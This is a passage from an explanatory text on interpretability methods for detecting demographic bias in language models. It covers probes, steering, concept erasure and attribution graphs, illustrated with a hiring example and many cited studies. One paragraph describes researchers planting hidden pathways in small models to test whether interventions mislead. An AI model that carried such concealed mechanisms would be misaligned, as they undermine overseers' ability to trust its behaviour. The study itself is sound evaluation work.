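A probe for gender can establish only the claim in the top row. The association with competence requires another direction, which Fuentes and Mueller (2026), in *Who Do Language Models Think Is Competent?*, built from a difference in means. They wrote sentences in which a user sounds like an expert ("I've studied this topic in depth for years") and others in which the user sounds like a beginner. Subtracting the beginners' average from the experts' gave a direction *e*. A prompt's expertise score is the extent of its last token's activations in that direction:

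$$E = \frac{h^{\top}e}{\lVert e \rVert}$$

They put 2,000 questions about 20 occupations to Gemma 2 2B, Gemma 2 9B and Llama 3 8B, varying how the user described themselves. The expertise score was higher for adults than for children, and usually higher for users whose job matched the question, as it should be. It also varied with attributes that shouldn't matter, though not always in line with stereotypes. In Gemma 2 9B, for example, it was high for users who said they were low-income, Hispanic or Black.

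The paper's text describes effects of race and gender on the score, but the caption to its main figure reports no significant ones. The effect of income is clearer, because income also changed the reading level of the models' answers. But the words "low income" might move the activations in the expert direction for reasons unrelated to competence.

Fuentes and Mueller also had the models judge 111 résumés for an IT job under names that suggested different races and genders. Hiring rates didn't differ significantly between the groups. In Llama 3 8B, rejected candidates often had higher expertise scores than accepted ones, so a lower score for women in that model wouldn't clearly mean a lower chance of an interview.

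Testing whether a model uses gender requires changing its activations, for instance by steering them or erasing the gender information. Without such an experiment, even an accurate probe is weak evidence that the model uses gender. In Van Koevering and Field's study, the sign-off names had virtually no effect on the replies, even though a probe could partly recover the names' gender. The replies apparently came from GPT-4 and the activations from Llama, so the study doesn't quite show that one model encodes gender without using it.

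Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026), in *Decodability is Not Causality*, made the comparison within Gemma 2 9B. They took a probe for truth and used a sparse autoencoder to break the model's activations into thousands of simpler features. Of the 100 features most closely aligned with the probe, only 12 were among the 100 that the model's true-or-false answers were most sensitive to, though this is far more than chance would produce. Removing features on both lists reversed between 13 and 27 percent of the answers, depending on how many they removed. Removing an equal number that were only on the probe's list reversed about 6 percent.

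### Checks on a positive result

A probe can score well because of what it has learned itself, rather than what the model represents. Van Koevering and Field used only twenty sign-off names. If the same names appeared in the training and test prompts, a probe could memorize which ones were labeled "woman", as it could for any other split of the names into two groups.

Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, proposed a way to measure this. They studied probes for parts of speech in ELMo, a language model from 2018. For the control task, they assigned each word in the vocabulary a random part of speech and kept it the same wherever the word appeared. These labels have no linguistic meaning, so a probe has to memorise them word by word. Selectivity is the difference between the two results:

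$$\text{selectivity} = \text{accuracy on the real task} - \text{accuracy on the control task}$$

A linear probe was 97.2 percent accurate on the real task and 71.2 percent accurate on the control task, a selectivity of 26 points. A small neural network used as a probe was 97.3 and 92.8 percent accurate, a selectivity of 4.5 points. The network would have looked slightly better on real-task accuracy alone, although it could memorise almost any labels. Selectivity also changed the comparison between layers. Linear probes were 0.6 points more accurate on ELMo's first layer than on its second, but 5.4 points less selective.

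To check a gender probe, an investigator could give each first name a random label. If the probe predicted those labels almost as well as it predicted gender, its success would be weak evidence that the model's internal states encode gender.

*Probing via Prompting* (2022) questions the assumption behind control tasks that success on random labels must come entirely from the probe. A method that looked highly selective in the paper's other tests still predicted about 74 percent of the random labels correctly. Activations often make it easy to identify the word the model is processing, which also helps a probe memorise labels.

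*Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of interpretability research, says that low selectivity leaves it unclear whether a probe has exploited irrelevant patterns. Researchers have adapted control tasks to shortcuts other than memorised words. The probes in *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) predicted which internal states from a chain of thought would succeed in a later experiment. Earlier states succeeded more often, so a probe could do well just by detecting a state's position in the chain. The researchers therefore trained control probes on labels shuffled among states at the same position. The real probes' AUC was higher than the control probes' by an average of 0.28 on Llama 3.1 8B and 0.26 on Qwen 2.5 7B.

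An investigator studying résumés could shuffle the gender labels within each occupation and train a control probe on the shuffled labels. The control probe could still learn that most of the nurses in the sample are women. If the real probe did better, it would have to be using information other than occupation.

Probes can also use shared wording as a shortcut. Researchers often build test sentences from templates, and if one template occurs mostly with women, a probe may only need to recognise that template to give the right answer. To prevent this, researchers can keep all versions of a template in the same set, either training or test. *Examining Social Attribution in LLM Reasoning* (2026) describes a stricter approach, in which each test used a type of scenario that was absent from training. It also compares the probes with a classifier that is given only the words of the scenario. If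 that classifier does just as well, the probe's accuracy isn't evidence that the model inferred anything beyond what the text makes obvious.

Even when a probe passes these tests, its accuracy may not depend on anything the model learned in training. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) takes its title from a 2009 experiment in which researchers put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people. A standard analysis, which didn't correct for the number of statistical tests, found apparently significant brain responses. The AI counterpart is a network with random weights, which has learned nothing but still turns different words into different activations, so a probe can recover much of the text.

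In one of the paper's tests, probes predicted whether film reviews were positive or negative from the activations of BERT, a small language model from 2018. They beat guessing at every layer. The researchers then trained the same kind of probe on 100 copies of BERT with random weights and calculated

$$p = \frac{1 + \text{number of random copies that did at least as well}}{100 + 1}$$

No layer of the trained model did significantly better than the random copies. For parts of speech, only the middle layers did. The paper notes that the other layers still contain this information, but much of it is already present in the numbers that represent each word before the first layer. Similarly, a probe might identify Claire as a woman from a random network because her name is in the prompt. Its success on the trained model would then not show that the model had learned to represent gender.

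A baseline that uses no network sometimes scores higher than a probe on a network with random weights. *Tool-Call Dependency Structure is Linearly Decodable in LLM Agent Residual Streams* (2026) studies probes that predict which steps of an AI agent's work depend on earlier ones. A probe on a copy of Qwen3-32B with random weights reached an AUC of 0.755, while a baseline using only five numbers that describe the positions of the steps reached 0.792.

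### When a probe finds nothing

If a probe does no better than chance, either the activations contain no readable trace of the attribute or the test was too weak to find it. Hai and Li (2026), in *When and Why Do Linear Bias Probes Fail?*, derive a formula for telling these apart. It depends on the share *a* of texts that mention the attribute, and on the separation *s* between the two groups' average activations, measured in standard deviations of the spread within each group. The highest AUC that any probe can reach is

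$$\text{AUC}_{\max}(a) = a^2\,\Phi\!\left(\frac{s}{\sqrt{2}}\right) + 2a(1-a)\,\Phi\!\left(\frac{s}{2\sqrt{2}}\right) + \frac{(1-a)^2}{2}$$

where Φ(*x*) is the probability that a draw from a standard normal distribution, the familiar bell curve, falls below *x*.

Each term covers one possible case when the investigator draws one text from each group. With probability *a*², both texts mention the attribute, their average scores are *s* apart, and the best probe ranks them correctly with probability Φ(*s*/√2). With probability 2*a*(1−*a*), only one mentions it, and the distance falls to *s*/2 because the formula assumes that neutral texts lie halfway between the groups. With probability (1−*a*)², neither text mentions it, and the probe ranks them correctly half the time.

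Suppose *s* is 8, a very large separation. The highest possible AUC is about 1.0 if every text mentions gender, 0.75 if 30 percent do, and 0.55 if 5 percent do. The model is the same in all three cases, so the AUC alone can't show how strongly the model encodes gender.

Whether 0.55 is distinguishable from 0.5 depends on the number of texts. A probe with no real signal, tested on *n* texts divided equally between the groups, has an AUC that varies around 0.5 with a standard deviation of about $1/\sqrt{3n}$. For 300 texts this is 0.033, so only a result above about 0.555 is significant at the 5 percent level. The condition for detecting a signal is

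$$\text{AUC}_{\max}(a) - \tfrac{1}{2} \;\ge\; \frac{z_{1-\delta} + z_{1-\gamma}}{\sqrt{3n}}$$

Here δ is the accepted risk of a false alarm, γ is the accepted risk of missing a signal, and each *z* is the point on the normal curve for that risk. With 300 texts and well-separated groups, at least 5 to 6 percent of the texts must mention the attribute for a probe to detect it, and even then the best probe will miss the signal about half the time. Reducing the risk of a miss to 20 percent requires about 9 percent of the texts to mention the attribute. Halving the detectable share takes roughly four times as many texts.

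Real probes need more than this theoretical minimum because they have to learn the direction from limited data. In simulations with a known separation, the required share was 2 to 2.5 times the minimum. Hai and Li also found that the formula's standard deviation is too small for cross-validation, in which each text is used in turn for training and testing. On pure noise, a test meant to give false alarms 5 percent of the time gave them 7 to 11 percent of the time. Hai and Li multiplied the standard deviation by 1.4 to correct this.

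They argue that below the threshold, an auditor should call a null result "underpowered" rather than "unbiased". For the same reason, Young and Matthews reported the smallest gap their pain study could detect.

Hai and Li tested the formula on GPT-2 in four sizes, BERT and Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, for gender, race, religion and age. When every sentence mentioned the attribute, the AUC rounded to 1.000 for all 24 model-attribute pairs, although the estimated separations ranged from 8 to 40, so the AUC on such sentences can't be used to rank models. With 300 sentences, 30 percent of which mentioned the attribute, the AUC fell to between 0.67 and 0.73, just below the predicted limit of about 0.75. When the share of sentences mentioning the attribute was varied, the formula's typical prediction error was 0.015 and its largest was 0.048. More complex probes usually did worse than linear ones. All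 six models are small or old by the standards of 2026, so the separations in current models may differ.

The template sentences also exaggerated the separation. When a language model paraphrased them, the estimated separation fell by about half or more. For gender in Qwen, it dropped from 8.3 to 2.8, and the AUC dropped from 1.000 to 0.984.

The formula assumes that each group's activations follow a normal distribution with the same spread, and that neutral texts carry no information about the group. Hai and Li show that the second assumption is false for ordinary text. They trained a gender probe only on sentences that stated someone's gender, then applied it to sentences that mentioned a profession but no gender. The probe separated male-dominated professions from female-dominated ones with an AUC between 0.69 and 0.87, which is evidence that the models associate gender with occupation.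 This association doesn't affect the main experiments, in which neutral sentences had random labels, but in real documents a profession can give a probe a signal about gender even when no text states it.

Hai and Li call these "bias probes", but the probes detect which group a text mentions. Even a null result from a large enough test would show only that a linear probe can't recover this information at the chosen layer, not that the model treats the groups alike.

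### What a probe can add to the explanation of one output

Suppose the employer removes Claire's name and pronouns from her résumé, and a probe that has passed these checks on anonymised résumés still gives her a high score for "woman". The rest of the text must then reveal her gender or something closely tied to it. Neither the rejection note nor a name swap could have shown this. The employer could then calculate the score after each line to find where it rises. If it jumps at the line saying she captained a women's hockey team, the employer can delete that line and rerun the prompt to see whether the chance of a yes changes.

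A low score would be harder to interpret, because gender might be readable at a different layer or only by a nonlinear probe. In two of Hai and Li's models, when 30 percent of the sentences mentioned the attribute, the last layer was never the best, and using the best layer raised the AUC by 0.01 to 0.06. A single score is also uncertain, since a probe with an AUC of 0.9 still ranks one pair in ten incorrectly. Like a name swap, a probe covers only an attribute that someone thought to test.

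A high score can't explain the rejection by itself, because women the model accepted may have equally high scores. It also can't explain the particular answer Claire received, because the model computes the résumé's activations before the decoder samples the first token of the answer. If Claire has a 50 percent chance of a "yes", the probe gives the same score whether the run ends in "yes" or "no".

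## Changing internal states to test whether they affect the output

A high probe score for "woman" does not show whether the model used that information when it rejected Claire. An investigator can test this by changing the activations partway through a run and letting the remaining layers run as usual. The prompt stays the same, so if the probability of "yes" changes, the altered activations caused it.

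Anderson, Wang and Visweswaran (2026), in *A Framework for Task-Agnostic Counterfactual Fairness in Transformers through Activation Steering*, describe one version, activation patching. In the résumé case it takes three runs. The investigator runs Claire's résumé, runs it again with Thomas's name, and saves the activations from both. She then runs Claire's résumé once more, but at one point in the model she replaces the activations with those from Thomas's run. If *M* is the log-odds of a yes, the effect is

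$$\Delta = M(\text{Claire's run with Thomas's activations at one point}) - M(\text{Claire's run})$$

A large Δ means the name's influence passes through that point. Anderson and colleagues applied the method to a model that reads tables of data, but it works the same way in language models.

Patching replaces everything that differs between the two runs at that point, including the spelling of the name and how common it is. To test the effect of gender alone, the investigator has to change only the part of the activations that encodes gender.

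### Changing activations along one direction

The difference-in-means direction θ, which points from the men's average activations towards the women's, offers a way to do this. Steering adds a multiple of it to the activations *h*:

$$h' = h + \alpha\theta$$

A positive strength α makes the activations more like those for women's résumés, and a negative one makes them more like those for men's. *MidSteer* (2026) also describes erasure, which subtracts whatever part of the activations lies along the direction. If *u* is θ scaled to a length of 1, then $u^{\top}h$, the projection, measures how far the activations extend that way, and erasure sets it to zero:

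$$h' = h - (u^{\top}h)\,u$$

Affine concept editing sets the projection to *b*, the midpoint between the two groups' averages:

$$h' = h - (u^{\top}h - b)\,u, \qquad b = \tfrac{1}{2}\left(u^{\top}\mu_{\text{women}} + u^{\top}\mu_{\text{men}}\right)$$

Suppose the average projection is 7 for women's résumés and 3 for men's, while Claire's is 6.5 and Thomas's is 3.2.

| Operation | Claire's projection | Thomas's projection |
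|---|---|---|
| None | 6.5 | 3.2 |
| Steering with α = −1 | 2.5 | −0.8 |
| Projecting the direction out | 0 | 0 |
| Affine concept editing | 5 | 5 |

Steering shifts the internal states for both applicants by the same amount, so it can show whether the answer responds to the direction, but it leaves the difference between the applicants in place. Projecting out the direction removes that difference but gives both applicants a value that is unusual for either group. Setting both values to the midpoint also removes the difference and stays closer to what the later layers normally receive.

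More elaborate edits don't always work better. *Taxonomy, Opportunities, and Challenges of Representation Engineering for Large Language Models* (2025) describes methods that match the spread of two groups' activations as well as their averages. *Principled Nonlinear Concept Erasure and Steering* (2026) compared this approach with matching only the averages by changing the gender encoded in a LLaMA model's activations and having a fixed classifier predict people's professions from the edited activations. Matching only the averages gave 82.3 percent accuracy. Matching the spread as well lowered accuracy to 77.1 percent and widened the fairness gap. The paper's own nonlinear method reached 81.8 percent, with a slightly smaller gap than matching only the averages.

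### Hiring prompts with realistic detail

Karvonen and Marks (2025), in *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, used affine concept editing on a hiring bias that simple tests had missed. They gave seven models 111 real IT résumés with names and pronouns that suggested different races and genders. Every prompt used one of four wordings to tell the model not to discriminate. With only a basic job description, the racial gap in interview rates, averaged over the four wordings, was at most 2 percentage points in every model.

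They then added Meta's name, the job locations and text from the company's careers page. The average racial gap rose to between 2 and 12 points in the four open-weight models, and to between 7 and 9 points in GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash. Under one wording, Mistral Small 24B had a gap of 15 points. These gaps favoured Black candidates. Gender gaps were usually smaller and favoured women.

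When the researchers asked the commercial models for a sentence or two of reasoning before the answer, the gaps shrank. The paper describes them as eliminated, but its tables still show an average racial gap of almost 4 points for GPT-4o, and the Claude comparison switches from Sonnet 4 to the older 3.5 Sonnet. Telling the models to accept only about the top 10 percent of candidates brought the gaps back to between 5 and 8 points.

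Karvonen and Marks suspected that the diversity language on Meta's careers page caused the gaps in favour of Black and female candidates, but gaps of similar size remained after they deleted it. Text from General Motors and Palantir also produced gaps in the same direction, so it is still unclear what triggers the bias.

Later work partly supports the direction of these gaps. In their hiring experiment, Gao and colleagues tested twelve models from 2024 or later for gender gaps. Ten favoured women, by 0.2 to 5.8 points, and two showed no clear gap. But *Small Changes, Big Impact* found better outcomes for men's résumés with Chinese or Caucasian markers than for women's with Malay or Indian ones. Testers therefore can't assume that current models always favour women or minorities.

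The models' stated reasons didn't reveal the bias. Karvonen and Marks searched the commercial models' reasoning for keywords and had GPT-4o review it, and found no case that cited race or gender. They also examined 63 résumés on which Claude Sonnet 4 changed its decision when the name and pronouns changed, with the same result. One résumé described a long career in military computing. Claude called the applicant's skills transferable and recommended an interview when the name was Tamika Williams, but counted a lack of experience at modern technology companies against the applicant when the name was Todd Baker.

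### What editing race and gender changed

Karvonen and Marks found their race and gender directions in a separate set of invented decisions, so they didn't fit the edit to the résumés. They averaged each group's activations over all tokens and subtracted one average from the other. They then divided each number in the result by its standard deviation, to keep a few highly variable activations from dominating, and scaled the result to a length of 1. The division changes the direction slightly, so the edit may leave some readable trace of race or gender. They moved the projections to the midpoint at every token and in every layer.

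The table shows interview rates with Meta's details in the prompt, averaged over the four wordings. MMLU is a multiple-choice test of general knowledge.

| Model | White / Black before | White / Black after | Change in MMLU score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 27B | 78.5% / 80.7% | 79.5% / 79.1% | −0.5 points |
| Gemma 3 27B | 81.2% / 85.1% | 86.5% / 86.9% | −1.1 points |
| Gemma 3 12B | 48.3% / 58.6% | 66.9% / 67.1% | −3.7 points |
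| Mistral Small 24B | 33.9% / 45.5% | 33.2% / 32.7% | −0.1 points |

The edit almost closed the racial gap in all four models. Karvonen and Marks report that no racial or gender gap exceeded 2.5 points after editing, but that limit applies to averages over the four wordings. With one wording, Gemma 3 12B favoured women by 5.4 points after the edit, up from 3.6 before. Averaging also lets opposite gaps cancel. The same model's racial gap after editing ranged from 1.8 points in favour of Black candidates to 2.7 in favour of White ones.

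Equal acceptance rates can also arise in different ways. In Mistral, the gap closed because the rate for Black candidates fell by 13 points. In Gemma 3 12B, the rates for both groups rose above the higher of the two original rates. Karvonen and Marks attribute the shifts in acceptance rates mainly to correcting bias, but removing a preference for one group doesn't explain why both groups' rates rose, so the edit probably changed something else in that model as well. With the simple prompts, where there was little bias to correct, overall acceptance rates moved by at most 1.8 points.

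When the researchers projected the directions out instead of using the midpoint, the Gemma 3 models could no longer give valid answers, perhaps because their activations are unusually large.

Another test removed the names and added a line to each résumé saying that the applicant belonged to a college's alumni technology network. The college was either historically Black (Howard or Morehouse) or mostly White (Georgetown or Emory). Gemma 3 12B and Mistral each favoured the Howard and Morehouse candidates by about 8 points on average, and the other two models by 2 to 3. After the edit to the models' internal states, three of the models had gaps of 1 point or less, while Gemma 3 12B favoured the Georgetown and Emory candidates by 2.

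Colleges also differ in prestige and location, as Karvonen and Marks acknowledge. But they had found the race direction in texts that didn't involve these colleges, and editing it removed most of the gap. This is good evidence that the models were partly responding to race, and a probe alone couldn't have provided it. The evidence isn't conclusive, because a direction that encodes race may also encode characteristics correlated with race.

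### Steering a model's estimate of expertise

Fuentes and Mueller steered the models' apparent estimate of a person's ability instead of race or gender. At the last token of each prompt in their hiring test, they added a multiple of their expertise direction *e*, which points from beginners' sentences towards experts', and counted how many applicants the model accepted.

| Model | Steered towards expertise | Not steered | Steered away from expertise |
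|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | 74.6% | 49.6% | 24.8% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 78.4% | 78.4% | 52.7% |
| Llama 3 8B | 98.9% | 95.3% | 41.2% |

Changing the activations along this direction changes hiring decisions, but the direction may not be specific to expertise. Fuentes and Mueller also built directions for qualities such as collaboration and adaptability, and most overlapped heavily. Steering Llama towards collaboration raised its hiring rate to 100 percent, and steering it away lowered the rate to 85.4 percent. All these directions may partly encode a generally favourable impression. The paper doesn't report steering along random directions of the same length, which would show how much any disturbance of that size affects the answers.

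A second direction, built from résumés that did or didn't match the job, reduced Llama's hiring rate to 2.7 percent. However, Fuentes and Mueller chose the layer and token for this direction by searching for where it most favoured "Yes" over "No", so the strong effect on hiring is partly a result of that selection.

The paper's data don't fully support its claims about demographics. The abstract lists gender and race among the influences on the models' representation of expertise, but the figure caption reports no significant differences for either. In the hiring results, the main text describes differences between demographic groups in the internal signals, but the appendix reports no significant ones. In Gemma 2 2B, the average expertise scores of the four race and gender groups ranged only from 34.91 to 35.07.

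The data therefore support the claim that the expertise direction can affect hiring decisions. They don't establish that an applicant's race or gender changes the score, but they don't rule out a small effect. In Gemma 2 2B, men scored about 0.13 higher than women, while accepted candidates scored only 0.23 higher than rejected ones. Comparing scores for the same résumé under different names would be a more sensitive test than comparing group averages.

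### Whether an unexpressed association counts as bias

Researchers often distinguish intrinsic bias, in a model's internal representations, from extrinsic bias, in its outputs. *A word association network methodology for evaluating implicit biases in LLMs* (2025) reports that measures of the two don't always correlate, which has led some researchers to doubt whether intrinsic measures are useful. Fuentes and Mueller, by contrast, count a model as biased if an irrelevant attribute such as race affects its internal assessment of a person, even when the output stays the same.

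The best argument for their view is that any test covers only a tiny share of the prompts a model will receive. The models that Karvonen and Marks tested looked fair until the prompt included a few paragraphs from a careers page. Fuentes and Mueller add that hostile prompts or further training can bring back behaviour that earlier training had suppressed. An auditor who ignores internal associations could approve a model that shows bias soon afterwards.

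Evidence also suggests that reducing associations makes decisions fairer. In *Let's Unlearn Stereotypes Before Decision-Making*, Arzaghi, Farashah and colleagues (2025) trained versions of Llama 3.1, Gemma 2 and Phi-3 on questions such as who often has trouble repaying a loan, so that "women" and "men" became more equally probable answers. When the models then classified people in credit, employment and income data, gender gaps were smaller in most settings, without a significant loss of accuracy. This suggests that associations and decisions share a cause, but the training changes a model's weights, so it doesn't isolate the effect of one association. *Bias after Prompting* (2025) likewise found that biases present in a model after its initial training can carry over to tasks that users set by prompting.

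One argument against treating a model's knowledge of social patterns as bias is that the model needs it to recognise a stereotype or explain discrimination. The knowledge doesn't affect an applicant if the model never uses it in the decision. Calling it bias would also rate a model that has this knowledge as worse than one that lacks it, even if both make the same decisions.

*Status Association Does Not Reliably Predict Decision Leakage* (Abdullah X, 2026) provides the most direct evidence for this side. Eight models, including Claude Sonnet 5 and Gemini 3.6 Flash, guessed the university prestige and type of school associated with Chilean surnames, then scored otherwise identical candidates with those surnames for jobs, university places, fellowships and legal aid. Gemini rated elite surnames 62 percentage points more likely than common ones to indicate high status, yet its average scores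 for the two groups of candidates differed by only 0.01 points. In five of the eight models, the data ruled out any effect on decisions larger than a tenth of a standard deviation. Across models, the correlation between the strength of the association and the effect on decisions was only 0.20 (*p* = 0.63).

That correlation is very imprecise because it is based on only eight models. The study also measured associations by asking the models for them, so it doesn't show whether activations would predict decisions any better. But the problem was known before this study. *Reference-Based Bias Detection in LLMs via Relative Representations of Hidden States* (2026) cites a 2021 comparison across many models that found no reliable correlation between bias in word representations and bias in tasks. It also cites work in which a correction improved the internal measure of bias, but the bias could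 still be recovered.

The dispute is partly about what "unfair bias" means. If it means an unjustified effect on outputs, an association that changes no output isn't unfair bias, though it may be a good reason to test the model on more prompts. Such an association would be a much stronger warning if internal measures could predict which models will become biased in new situations. Karvonen and Marks looked for this and found a suggestive correlation, but they had few models and many ways to analyse them. When they tried to predict which anti-bias instructions would fail, the results were inconsistent.

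### When the intervention creates the effect

Steering can change a decision even if the model doesn't normally make the decision that way. Fuentes and Mueller chose a strength of 5 for Gemma 2 2B in their question-answering test, and apparently used the same strength for hiring. Since *e* is the difference between the expert and beginner averages, adding 5*e* shifts the activations by five times that difference. Ordinary résumés may never produce such activations, so the model's behaviour under them may be irrelevant to its normal decisions.

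Even replacing one natural value with another can produce an unnatural state. Grant, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks*, give a simple geometric example. Suppose a model's activations consist of two numbers, and all natural activations fall within a circle of radius *r* around zero. The points (*r*, 0) and (0, *r*) are both on the edge of the circle. An intervention that takes the first number from one and the second from the other produces (*r*, *r*). Its distance from the centre is

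$$\sqrt{r^2 + r^2} \approx 1.41\,r$$

which puts it well outside the circle. Grant and colleagues found that several common interventions on real models also produce activations outside the natural range. This is harmless if the later layers ignore the unusual part. It is misleading if the unusual part triggers a computation that never runs on ordinary prompts, because the intervention can then produce the expected answer for the wrong reason.

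Liu and Chen (2026), in *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism*, tested how well researchers could detect this. They planted hidden pathways in four small open-weight models (GPT-2, two Pythia models and Qwen2.5-7B). The pathways were inactive on every test prompt, so the models behaved as before. One task was to continue sentences such as "The king from Paris said that" with "he" or "she". After each intervention, Liu and Chen switched off the planted pathways to see whether the new answer had depended on them.

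Two common measures of abnormality in the altered activations were worse than guessing at identifying the misleading successes on this task, with AUCs between 0.21 and 0.46. Methods that search for the most effective change are especially prone to such successes. When Liu and Chen trained such a search on models with the more easily detectable kinds of planted pathway, 81 to 100 percent of its successes on the gender task came mostly from those pathways.

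In models without planted pathways, the problem was usually rare. At most 0.8 percent of successful interventions in GPT-2 and the Pythia models depended on neurons being active outside their normal ranges. The exception was Qwen2.5-7B on a task about singular and plural verbs, where the rate was about 30 percent when Liu and Chen kept the search away from the main signal the model normally uses. Their check can miss pathways in which every neuron stays within its normal range and only the combination is unusual, so the true rates could be higher.

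The affine edit by Karvonen and Marks carries less of this risk than strong steering. They didn't search for directions that would close the hiring gap, and the midpoint is usually a fairly ordinary value. But they edited every token in every layer, and the combined result may still be unusual, which might be why Gemma 3 12B accepted more candidates of both races.

The employer could apply the same edit for gender to the model's internal states as it processes Claire's and Thomas's résumés. If the gap between their chances of a yes closes, and random edits of the same size leave it unchanged, the model was probably using gender, or something closely tied to it, when it gave Claire a lower chance. If the gap remains, the model may be responding to the name itself or encoding gender in a way that one direction doesn't capture.

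## Tracing an output through a model's internal features

Probing and steering can only test attributes that someone has thought of. Feature-based methods instead break the activations into thousands or millions of recurring patterns, label them, and trace which ones contributed to a particular word of the output.

### Why single neurons are hard to interpret

A model's neurons are the individual numbers computed inside each layer's small network. Labelling them often fails because many respond to a mixture of unrelated concepts, as *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025) explains. This mixing probably occurs because a model has to represent more concepts than it has neurons, so it spreads each concept across many neurons, an arrangement called superposition.

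Two neurons can represent three concepts this way. Suppose "nurse" is (1, 0), "invoice" is (−0.5, 0.87) and "Spain" is (−0.5, −0.87). The pair of numbers identifies each concept when it occurs alone. But the first neuron has the same value for "invoice" as for "Spain", so it has no sensible label of its own. If "invoice" and "Spain" occur together, their sum is (−1, 0), the opposite of "nurse". The arrangement works only because any one passage involves few of the concepts a model represents.

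### How a sparse autoencoder finds features

A sparse autoencoder is a small network that rewrites the activations as a longer list of numbers, most of them zero. Researchers train it on activations that the language model computes while processing a large amount of text. The encoder turns the activations *h* into feature activations *z*, which measure how strongly each feature responds, and the decoder rebuilds *h* from them:

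$$z = \text{ReLU}(W_{\text{enc}}h + b_{\text{enc}}), \qquad \hat h = W_{\text{dec}}z + b_{\text{dec}}$$

ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. Each column of $W_{\text{dec}}$ is one feature's direction, so the reconstruction adds up the directions of the active features in proportion to their strength. Training adjusts the weights to minimise

$$\lVert h - \hat h \rVert^2 + \lambda \sum_i z_i$$

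The first term is the reconstruction error. The second is the sparsity penalty, which grows with the total activity of the features, and λ sets its weight. Without the penalty, the autoencoder could reconstruct the activations using hundreds of features at once, none of them easier to interpret than a neuron.

The penalty also makes the autoencoder ignore weak patterns. Suppose a pattern of size *s* lies exactly along one feature's direction, which has a length of 1 and doesn't overlap with any other. The best activation for that feature minimises $(s-z)^2 + \lambda z$, which gives

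$$z = \max\left(0,\; s - \tfrac{\lambda}{2}\right)$$

If λ is 2, a pattern of size 5 gets an activation of 4, and a pattern of size 0.8 gets none. The weaker pattern is still in the model, and later layers may use it, but the autoencoder leaves it in the reconstruction error.

Training produces features without labels. To label one, researchers read the passages in which it is most active and check which output tokens it makes more probable, or they have a language model do this. Ameisen and colleagues found people's labels generally more reliable than a model's, but they themselves at first thought one feature represented sums ending in 5, when it responded to adding a number ending in 6 to one ending in 9.

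A label also depends on the texts that the labeller reads. In *Can SAEs Reveal and Mitigate Racial Biases of LLMs in Healthcare?*, Ahsan and Wallace (2025) used published labels, based on general text, for features in Google's Gemma 2 models. One feature had a label about vehicle maintenance and repairs, but in hospital notes it responded to mentions of heart valve replacement. Another, supposedly about highway development, responded to words such as "bypass". The researchers had Llama 3.1 70B write new labels from hospital notes.

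### From a list of features to a graph

A sparse autoencoder shows which features are active at one point in a model, but not how they produce the features in later layers. Ameisen and colleagues at Anthropic, which develops Claude, therefore used a related tool called a transcoder. *DifFRACT* (Mazur, Konovalova and Alanov, 2026), which extends the method to image generators, explains the difference. An autoencoder reconstructs activations from themselves, while a transcoder predicts the output of a layer's small network from its input and can therefore replace that network.

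The first step is to replace the small network in every layer with transcoder features. In Anthropic's version, a feature takes its input at one layer and can contribute to the output of that layer and all later ones. For an 18-layer research model, the replacement produced the same next token as the original on only about half of the test prompts. The test excluded prompts where the original's prediction was wrong or had a confidence above 80 percent.

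To explain one output, the researchers then correct the replacement model for the prompt that produced it. They add an error term at each layer for whatever the features failed to reconstruct. They also hold the attention patterns, which determine how much information each token takes from earlier ones, at their values from the original run. The corrected version gives exactly the same output as the original model on this prompt, though it may compute that output differently.

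With these parts fixed, the direct effect of one feature on another is a simple product. If $a_s$ is the activation of feature *s* and $w_{s \to t}$ is its effective weight on feature *t*, the link between them is

$$A_{s \to t} = a_s\, w_{s \to t}$$

The effective weight sums all the direct routes from *s* to *t*, including those through attention. The links into a feature add up to its total input. If this total is above the feature's threshold, it becomes the feature's activation; otherwise the activation is zero. Together, the links form a feature attribution graph that runs from the prompt's tokens to the possible next tokens.

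Claire's rejection might have the following graph, with invented numbers and only three features.

| Link | Activation × weight | Contribution |
|---|---|---|
| "woman's first name" → "weak application" | 4 × 0.5 | 2.0 |
| "no management experience" → "weak application" | 3 × 1.0 | 3.0 |
| error term → "weak application" | – | 1.0 |
| "weak application" → answer "no" | 6 × 0.5 | 3.0 |
| "woman's first name" → answer "no" | 4 × 0.25 | 1.0 |
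| error term → answer "no" | – | 1.0 |

The first three contributions add up to the activation of 6 for "weak application", and the last three add up to the raw score of 5 for "no". Claire's name contributes 1 point to that score directly. It also supplies a third of the input to "weak application", which contributes 3 points, so the name adds another 1 point indirectly. In total, the name accounts for 2 of the 5 points, the missing experience for 1.5 and the error terms for 1.5.

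A real graph can have millions of links, so Ameisen and colleagues prune it next. They add up each node's influence along every path to the output, as CAGE does for sentences, and remove the nodes and links that matter least. This typically leaves a tenth of the nodes and reduces the share of the behaviour explained by about 20 percent. The pruned graph often still has hundreds of nodes, so the researchers group similar features by hand.

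An investigator needs both Claire's and Thomas's graphs to explain why they got different answers. If Thomas's graph has a "man's first name" feature that also adds 2 points to "no", the names explain none of the difference, even though Claire's name looks like the largest single cause in her graph.

### Testing the graph in the original model

The graph describes the replacement model, so the last step is to suppress a feature in the original model and check whether the predicted changes occur. In Claire's case, setting "woman's first name" to zero should lower "weak application" from 6 to 4 and the score for "no" from 5 to 3.

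In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) ran tests like this on Claude 3.5 Haiku, a commercial model from 2024. They asked it to complete a sentence about the capital of the state containing Dallas, and it answered "Austin". In the graph, features for Dallas activated features for Texas, which combined with features for naming a capital to produce "Austin". A shortcut from Dallas to "Austin" that skipped Texas also contributed to the answer.

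Suppressing the Dallas features weakened the Texas features but had little effect on the features for naming a capital, as the graph predicted. When the researchers suppressed the Texas features and activated the California features, the model answered "Sacramento". This is strong evidence that the model used an intermediate representation of the state, because swapping the state features wouldn't change the answer in this way if the model relied on a memorised link between "Dallas" and "Austin".

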